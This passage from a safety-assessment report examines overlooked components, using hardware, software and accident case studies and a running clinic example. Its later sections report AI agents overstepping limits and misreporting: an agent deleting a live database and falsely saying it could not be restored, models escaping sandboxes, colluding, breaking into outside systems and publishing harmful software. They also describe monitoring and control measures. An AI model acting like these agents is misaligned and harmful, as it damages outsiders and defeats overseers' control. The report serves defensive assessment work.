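| Cause of the hardware failures | Reports | Cause of the software failures | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, manufacture or installation | 8 | Design and modelling errors | 9 |
| Human error, such as poor maintenance | 7 | Wrong logic settings | 5 |
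| Ageing, wear or another internal fault | 5 | Wrong configuration or setpoints | 5 |
| Environment | 1 | Inadequate procedure | 1 |
| Other | 2 | | |

Only 5 of the 23 hardware failures came from ageing, wear or a similar fault inside the part. The claim that hardware fails at random is therefore a simplification, at least for digital equipment. Some of the eight design, manufacturing and installation faults could have been present in every copy of a part. Half of the software failures involved settings, so a reviewer who read only the program's code could have missed them. This supports the clinic's decision to put its configuration store in class 1.

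Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, also searched a broader database that the industry keeps for its own use. They found 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that probably involved digital equipment. Hardware was involved in 489 and software in 178, with 31 counted in both groups. The database gives no cause for 433 of the hardware events and 109 of the software events. Ageing was the most common known hardware cause, but the researchers warn that the events with known causes may not represent the others.

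More than half of the 636 events affected either radiation monitors or the plant's main process computer, both of which risk analysts generally leave out of their models. Liu and his co-authors say that frequency should not be read as importance for risk. The clinic's help desk might likewise get a call every week about frozen screens and one call in five years about two patients whose records the feed has swapped, so ranking components by number of complaints would put the screens first.

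No one can calculate a reliable failure rate from these databases either, because they don't consistently record how many devices were in service or for how long. Twenty failures among thirty computers would be a far worse record than twenty among a million.

### How often digital failures affect several parts at once

An earlier review by Brookhaven National Laboratory covered 2005 to early 2016. According to NRC's Idaho study, the Brookhaven team started with 618 reports, found 97 that involved digital systems, and judged 18 of those (nearly one in five) to be potential or confirmed common-cause failures. In one 2011 case, valves that should have sealed off the reactor's containment building failed to close after someone used a wrong torque value.

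A 2008 EPRI study of 322 digital events is more reassuring. Of the 49 events in safety systems, 27 involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel, but EPRI found no case in which such a defect had disabled a whole safety system. The closest case was a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked the signals to start emergency cooling, though operators could have started the cooling by hand. The clinic should check whether its own self-tests could interfere with its safeguards in a similar way, since a test routine has access to the safeguard it tests.

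EPRI's result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Reactor safety systems rarely have to act, so a shared defect can stay hidden for years. Better quality control in safety systems may also explain the result, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

International data suggest that digital equipment has a higher rate of common-cause failure. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) counts failures in groups of similar components that do the same job at the same plant. A group-year is one group observed for one year.

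| Equipment | Common-cause events | Events in which the whole group failed | Group-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 |
| Digital control | 10 | 5 | 59 |

Pumps had one event in about 87 group-years, and a tenth of the events disabled the whole group. Digital control had one event in about six group-years, and half of the events disabled the whole group. Systematic failure would produce this pattern, but ten events is a very small sample. The project began collecting digital events only recently, and its members plan to use them to learn about design rather than to compile statistics. If countries started by reporting the equipment that had caused problems, the reported digital rate would be higher than the true rate.

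In the older records, digital systems also often acted when they didn't need to. Analysts sorted 62 digital events from 1990 to 1993 by effect, and in 24 of them a system had shut something down or started it up unnecessarily. A reviewer who looked only for systems that failed to respond would have missed more than a third of the events.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

If identical copies of a program fail together, an obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, independently of one another, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

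Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students wrote their programs in Pascal and did not communicate with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

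Two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. A few kinds of fault, mainly in particular geometric calculations, accounted for most of these coincident failures. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, though they had not copied one another.

Two programs can fail together far more often than independence would imply simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But even if their failures on the hard inputs are unrelated, both fail on 1% of those inputs, which is 1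 in 10,000 of all inputs and a hundred times the rate under independence.

Theorists supported the result, and the debate moved on to whether several versions are still worth paying for. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes both sides. Eckhardt and Lee argued that independence can't be assumed even in principle, because every team works from the same imperfect specification and programmers with similar training will misread it in similar ways. Littlewood and Miller thought that different development methods might still improve reliability. Hatton partly repeated the experiment with another problem and also found no independence, but maintained that several versions can be better than one. Both sides can be right, because separate versions may reduce failures by a useful amount but by far less than multiplying their failure probabilities would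 suggest.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Ron and his co-authors repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On one million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times.

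Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

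Voting still reduced failures, from 387 in a million for the average program to 131 in a million for the average group of three voting by majority. But more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group can easily outvote unless one of them shares its mistake. About two thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average, mostly through mistakes their members shared.

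That experiment used a single specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Voting among five programs raised the average share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that potential gain.

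Asking a model to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed. An AI company that runs one model twice, adding "you are a careful reviewer" the second time, should therefore not count this as two independent checks. Shared failures were also more pronounced on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Part of that increase arises because the measure grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, but some of it seems to be real. This is a problem for safeguards, which people need most in unusual situations.

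The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and many of their models were small or fairly old. The exact percentages will change with newer models.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Many deployments, like the clinic's, use a second language model to check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using published results from two large collections of multiple-choice questions.

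| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Having a different supplier is therefore poor evidence that a checker is independent.

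*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Giving weaker models equal votes probably lowered the vote's score, but if the errors had been independent, a majority of 15 reasonably good models would almost always have been right.

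These percentages apply only to questions that both models get wrong, so they are not the rate at which a checker misses errors. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 3. Now suppose both are wrong on 40 questions and agree on 60% of those. If the second model checked the first by answering each question itself and comparing answers, it would miss 24 of the first model's 100 errors instead of about 3.

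*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both parts of the problem in one measure. It calculates the share of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all the questions that at least one model gets wrong. In the example, that is 24 of 160 questions, or 15%. This figure is more useful for a safety decision than the 60% because it also depends on how often the two models are wrong together.

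A weak checker can also reject correct work. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated models more accurate than itself. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark another model's correct answer as wrong. At the clinic, a screening model weaker than the drafting model might flag good orders and delay medicines, so upgrading only the drafting model could increase false alarms.

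Checking a prescription differs from answering a multiple-choice question because the screening model can see the draft and may find a mistake that it would have made if it had written the order itself. Today's models are also considerably stronger than most of those in the 2025 study. The clinic needs to measure the screening model's performance directly. It can collect wrong orders that the drafting model has actually produced, run them through the screening model, and count how many get past. Errors invented for the test may be easier to spot than those that both models tend to accept. A check that uses other information, such as the pharmacy's dispensing history, also avoids some of the mistakes the models share.

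### What a clean test record can prove

Testers often report that a system ran thousands of times without a failure. How much this proves follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

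(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce a record with no failures less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this could mean in a million orders |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
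| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The clinic's language model could complete 3,000 runs without an error and still produce the assumed 1,000 wrong drafts a year. Showing that the record feed makes fewer than 1 error in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without an error.

The worst program in Ron's experiment passed all 200 entry tests and then failed on 10,469 of the million cases, about 1 in 96. Passing 200 tests only supports a failure rate below 1.5%, and this program was within that bound. A program that fails this often has about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests, so it isn't surprising that one of the 69 attempts did.

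If one of the *n* trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Fixing the fault creates a new program, which needs its own *n* trials. Developers may prefer to report only the trials that passed, but leaving out the failure would make the system look safer than the tests showed.

The calculation also assumes that the testing detects every failure. If a language model marks the results and detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles, and 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate bound of only 1 in 500. The marking model is likely to miss failures when it is similar to the model under test, because their errors are correlated.

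The trials have to resemble real use. Testing the same 30 prescriptions 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but covers only 30 cases, so it provides very little evidence about other prescriptions. Even a good sample becomes outdated when the inputs change. If the clinic starts treating children, the model will have to calculate small doses that were not in the old trials, and nobody can use the old bound to work out how often it will get them wrong.

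An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose one wording in a million makes the model approve a forged request. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and it might never matter in ordinary use. But an attacker who finds that wording can send it every day, and the model will fail every time. Testers who search for such wordings can show that an attack exists. If they find none, the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply, because their attempts were not a random sample of what an attacker will try.

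A record of failure-free runs is evidence only about the version that was tested. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change to one part does not affect another, and so keep the evidence for the unaffected part. This is much harder for a retrained language model, because training can change its behaviour on any input. If the clinic gets a new model every month, it needs 36,000 failure-free runs a year to keep claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and it cannot combine runs from different months to support a stronger claim.

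## What accident and incident investigations found about overlooked components

A clean test record shows only how a component behaved under the conditions tested. Accident investigators find out what it did when conditions changed, and often why people had trusted it. For scoping, the useful facts are what people thought the component was for, how they ranked it, and what it did. An assessor can then ask which of the three scoping questions would have identified it: whether its failure can start harm, whether a safeguard relies on it, and whether it can do harm by acting without a valid demand.

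### Old software in new machines

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) describe six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Without the target in place, the strong beam could hit the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware interlocks (circuits that physically prevent an unsafe combination) to guard against this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection, and some of the software was carried over from the older machines.

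AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, hardly considered the software a source of danger. Its 1983 fault tree covered computer hardware failures but left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that the company had tested the program thoroughly and that programs don't wear out. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Yet the machine relied almost entirely on software for safety, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university summary of the case.

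One fault occurred when an operator corrected a setting too quickly for part of the program to register the change. Another came from a counter whose maximum value was 255. It returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a check on the position of the turntable that carried the target.

The software would have been in scope under the first scoping question because a wrong setting could start an overdose, and under the second because the checks against a wrong setting ran in the same program. AECL looked at the hardware instead. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, its engineers suspected a switch and changed the design around it. They claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed.

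In February 1987 AECL announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner call the circuit an independent safety mechanism, effective against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use. An assessor who finds a "hardware interlock" on a diagram should therefore check whether software controls it.

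The first Ariane 5 rocket also carried software from an earlier model. It broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board found the fault in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The Ariane 5 team had treated the unit as a whole as important. The rocket carried two, one active and one on standby, and the supplier had tested them in harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce. The overlooked part was a function inside the unit that aligned it before launch. This function served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping it running had let staff restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 team kept this feature so that the old and new rockets could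 share software.

During the flight, the function calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit. The standby unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same a fraction of a second later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket tore apart.

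Asking the third question would have revealed two problems. The alignment function was running when nothing needed it, and the shutdown was spurious because both units were still healthy. Lions blames a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failure. The spare unit did not help because both units ran the same program and processed the same number.

The inquiry board also found that engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow in this way but had protected only four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these values could not grow too large. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that reasoning. The code contained no direct reference to a justification for leaving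 the variables unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have struggled to notice the decision.

Simulations of the whole flight could have exposed the problem, but the engineers ran them with simulated inertial units instead of real ones. The clinic could make the same mistake by testing its prescription agent on a simulated record feed in which no two patients share a name.

The board recommended that the programme reconsider its definition of critical components to account for software failures, particularly single points of failure. It also recommended that reviews include people from outside the project and assess the substance of arguments, rather than only confirm that someone had done the verification.

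### Protective software that acted without cause

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. The software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first it worked only at high speed, could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let it be triggered by a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

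Boeing's engineers rated unprompted activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because they expected pilots to counter it with the ordinary controls, according to the 2019 report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee on the first crash. Boeing therefore did not have to carry out the detailed failure analysis that a higher rating would have required.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after false readings from one sensor on each plane repeatedly activated MCAS, an automated flight-control function. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of how pilots would respond to MCAS had not included a faulty sensor, which sets off several confusing alerts at the same time. An international panel of aviation authorities also found that the certification documents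 had never presented MCAS as one complete function.

The third scoping question applies to MCAS. Boeing had asked a version of it and got the wrong answer. Once the software could move the tail four times as far as before based on one sensor's reading, Boeing needed to ask the question again without assuming that pilots would recover quickly. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and never to push the nose down so hard that a pilot can't counteract it by pulling back on the controls.

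In July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that watches computers for attacks, did damage on a much larger scale. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where one fault can crash the whole machine. Customers could hold back new versions of the program, but not the content updates that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike sent those to everyone at once, so in practice content had fewer safeguards than code.

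On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike content update crashed more than 8 million Windows systems, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the most prominent cause was that the update required 21 inputs but the sensor supplied 20, so the program read memory outside its bounds. A separate program that validates content had let the update through.

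CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but many of the computers that kept crashing and restarting could not download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The content file qualifies under all three questions. A faulty file could start a harmful event, the sensor depended on the file's content to recognise attacks, and the crash hit healthy machines that nobody was attacking. The file corresponds to the clinic's configuration store, and under the nuclear rule for support components it would initially have been assigned to the same class as the program that reads it. CrowdStrike later added a check on the number of inputs, began releasing content in stages, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

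### AI agents that reached further than intended

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, wrote on social media that he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

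The agent was connected to the database so that it could build and test an application, and Replit has published no formal ranking of that connection. Asking the first question would have identified the connection, because it let the agent delete live data, an ability that Lemkin's instruction did not remove. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Restoring data is a safeguard, and for a time Lemkin relied on the agent, which had just failed, to tell him whether that safeguard would work.

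Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that such a deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. The public account is based on Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, so it is weaker evidence than an official investigation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model that can work alone for very long periods. A network restriction was meant to keep the model's work inside a sandbox. The restriction had looked adequate partly because earlier models gave up without trying for long to get past it. The new model kept trying, and it posted a research result on a public website even though its users had told it to post only to an internal channel.

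OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. The second scoping question applies because the restriction was itself the safeguard. The contest's instructions, which asked entrants to post publicly, also belonged on the list because the model read and followed them. As with Ariane 5, a component with a good record met conditions that its record did not cover. A more persistent model can make every restriction around it less effective, so an assessor has to review the restrictions whenever the model changes.

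The most serious incident involved a shared internal service that supplied software packages to machines on which OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. OpenAI meant to isolate these machines from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents under test in July 2026 escaped the isolation, exchanged messages with agents in other test runs, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

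OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand. But it had focused its monitoring on major training runs and on models already in use inside the company, which it considered the highest risk, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The evaluation ran without those monitors and without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. Asking the second question would have identified the package service as a support component for a critical safeguard, because the isolation depended on it.

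After the incident, OpenAI measured how far a model's surroundings affect this behaviour. Adding the ChatGPT product's software and standing instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and used only one set of tasks. The result is still better evidence for including the surroundings in the scope than the incident alone, because the researchers deliberately changed them and measured the difference.

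The set of test tasks was one of two less obvious components that contributed to the incident, because a persistent agent that can't solve a task has a reason to look elsewhere for a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The other overlooked component was the route staff used to pass on warnings. In late May, one team noticed forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the package service. The leaders who handled that outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were, and testing resumed once the service was repaired.

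OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of these runs, models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. The component at fault was the configuration of a test environment that an outside company, Irregular, provided. Neither company knew that the environment had a live internet connection, and Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that it had none.

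In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

Asking the first question would have identified the test range's configuration as a risk, since one wrong setting could turn an exercise into an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that a test range may appear low-risk because its targets are fictional. Occasional checks of the results were unlikely to catch the problem. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, and a random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about an 88% chance of missing all six runs in question.

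It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the environment and how much to the models. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also named two alignment problems. The models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a further assessment, Anthropic added that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

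An assessor should put both the environment and the model on the list of components that need independent assurance. The models could not have harmed outsiders without the internet connection, but they also behaved differently from one another. One of the three stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while another recognised this and carried on. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

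Another case came to light in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the Australian Medicare portal, which provides statistics on public health insurance. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that this happened during a training exercise on questions about health data and government spending. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, so neither OpenAI nor the government had much reason to make its access restriction a high priority. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

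The first question covers the agent's web access, and the second concerns a less obvious weakness. If only another organisation's access control stops an agent, that control has become a safeguard in the deployment. Its owner may not know the deployment exists and has not agreed to act as its last barrier. A developer needs its own limits on which sites an agent may use and how.

Detection and notification also failed. Cyprus Mail reported that the Australian government was investigating why its systems had not detected the access. BOL News reported that OpenAI learned of the access in August and sent its first notice to a general email inbox on 10 September. That was at least ten weeks after the access occurred. The investigation was still under way in late September, so these details may change.

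### What the developers changed

OpenAI's clearest commitment after the Hugging Face incident came in August 2026, when it said it had designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself open unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. In the terms of the clinic's analysis, OpenAI was trying to remove every cut set with only one member. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges.

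OpenAI has not published a test of whether the design achieves this aim. An outside assessor could check by assuming that an agent fully controls one service, tracing what it could then reach, and repeating this for each service. The assessor would also need to check whether the remaining barriers could fail for the same reason, for example because two of them run the same isolation software.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after its activity is flagged. The monitoring uses about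 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, which would have left enough time even with an hour's delay. But the company had improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform on a new kind of incident.

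After the public posting, OpenAI paused access to the long-running model and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an outcome that nobody would approve. It then replayed earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be low in severity, but it gave no counts. It restored limited access and kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

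Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its evaluations now have a monitor that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It has also asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, unless the test needs it.
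- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State in the instructions what is out of bounds, worded as a rule for the model to follow. A statement that "you do not have internet access" can turn out to be false, whereas "you should not access the internet" still applies if a connection exists.
- Monitor each run while it is happening, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic had begun to fix some of its weak components before the incidents came to light. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including tasks a model could pass by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents, and a model it deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks attacked simulated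 outside systems. Even so, training tasks are easy to leave off a list of deployment components because they are no longer present once the model is in use.

The new monitors also need a spurious-action check. A false alarm that ends a test early could make a model look less capable than it is, and the developer might then choose weaker safeguards for the released version. Neither company has published a false-alarm rate for its new monitors, so an assessor should ask for one.

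### How much the investigations can prove

These accounts differ a good deal in quality. The Ariane board recovered both inertial units, read their memory and reproduced the failure in simulation, so there is little doubt about the mechanism. The Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation, and Leveson warns in *Medical Devices* that information on how AECL managed its software is incomplete.

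CrowdStrike, OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated themselves first. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's timeline runs from 12 May to 19 July. The missed warnings in May and the agents' access to OpenAI's cluster both fall outside the week they reviewed.

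Even where the mechanism is clear, the components escaped proper scrutiny in different ways, and the three questions would not have fixed every case.

| What went wrong in the scoping | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody examined the component as a source of harm | The Therac-25's software; the internet setting in Anthropic's tests |
| People knew the component could do harm but gave it too little scrutiny | MCAS; CrowdStrike's content updates; OpenAI's evaluations |
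| People examined the component closely but missed a function inside it | Ariane's inertial reference system |

The questions are most useful when nobody has considered a component. The MCAS team asked the right question and still got the wrong answer, so an outsider also has to test the assumptions behind the answer. For Ariane, asking about the inertial unit as a whole would have produced an unsurprising "yes" and might have changed nothing. Someone had to ask about each function running inside it, which is why Lions wrote that engineers must identify critical software "at a very detailed level".

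Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because an investigator traces one path back from the wreckage, while the designers had to consider a very large number of possible paths. Lions acknowledges that reviewers on a programme of that size successfully handle thousands of problems and potential failures. Asking the three questions would have flagged the alignment function, but nobody can say how many harmless functions it would also have flagged, or whether a team with a limited budget would have reached the alignment function in time.

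Assessors can also look for the wrong kind of fault if they generalise from a famous accident. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions that nobody planned for. Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of aviation is consistent with this, as are Ariane and MCAS. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors were involved, so an assessor who knew only that case might spend the whole budget on reading code.

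The largest gap in the evidence is that investigators rarely study well-scoped deployments that had no accident, so their findings cannot show how much harm good scoping prevents. The Therac-25 case is a partial exception, because its predecessor, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults but still had hardware interlocks. Under the conditions that led to overdoses on the Therac-25, the Therac-20 blew fuses, which staff treated as a nuisance. People understood what the interlocks had been preventing only when they looked into it after the Therac-25 accidents.

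Anthropic's review is less selective than most accident evidence because it started from a large set of test records. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But four of the six came from the same evaluation, and the tests differed in their environments and risks, so an assessor could not use this figure as a failure rate for another deployment.

Organisations could record how they ranked each component and why, so that investigators can compare the record with the cause of any later accident. Even without an accident, a reviewer can closely examine a random sample of low-ranked components to estimate how often the ranking is wrong.

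## Studies of the permissions given to AI agents

An assessor can examine an agent's permissions before anyone uses the agent, whereas investigators usually examine a component after it has caused harm. A valve can only open, close or stick halfway when it shouldn't, but an agent can wrongly take any action it has permission to take. A spurious-action pass like the clinic's therefore can't cover a general-purpose agent by listing its malfunctions one at a time. The assessor can instead list the agent's permissions, which together limit the harm it can do by acting without cause. For example, an agent that has no way to write to the pharmacy's queue can't put an order there, even if it misreads a record or receives a malicious email.

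Instructions don't limit what an agent is able to do, as the Replit deletion showed. An assessor should therefore make each permission a separate node in the dependency graph.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The main rule for permissions is the principle of *least privilege*, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving a component exactly the rights its job needs. If a hotel cleaner loses a key that opens only the third floor, the other floors stay safe.

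In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a different problem, the *confused deputy*, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user without access to the folder told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

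An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy, because it takes requests from many people and reads text from many more. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a company assistant that runs under the company's credentials. An employee with no access to a confidential code store can ask the assistant to fetch the code. The tools that agents use can have the same flaw. Many agents connect to tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research showing that these servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling.

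Least privilege doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the clinic's agent needs access to psychiatric notes because doctors ask about them. A receptionist who isn't allowed to open those notes could still ask the agent to summarise them. The clinic has to make the agent act with the rights of whoever is asking, which Goel calls on-behalf-of authentication. This reduces the problem, but the clinic has to manage a separate set of access tokens for each user.

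### Working out effective permission

Goel models an agent as a language model, its tools, the environment it runs in, and its privileges. The environment belongs in the model because it often contains authority that nobody deliberately gave the agent, which Goel calls *ambient authority*. For example, any command the agent runs may be able to read a password stored on its machine for another program, and an assessor who reads only the list of tools will miss this.

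The agent's *effective permission* is everything it can in fact cause to happen, whatever anyone intended. An assessor can work it out in rounds:

1. List every action the agent can take directly, with its tools and with any credentials in its environment.
2. For each action, find the programs and people that respond to it, and add what they can then do.
3. Repeat the second step for the newly added actions until a round adds nothing.

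If *E* is the current list and *R(E)* is everything that the actions in *E* can trigger, the assessor repeatedly replaces *E* with *E* ∪ *R(E)* until *E* stops growing.

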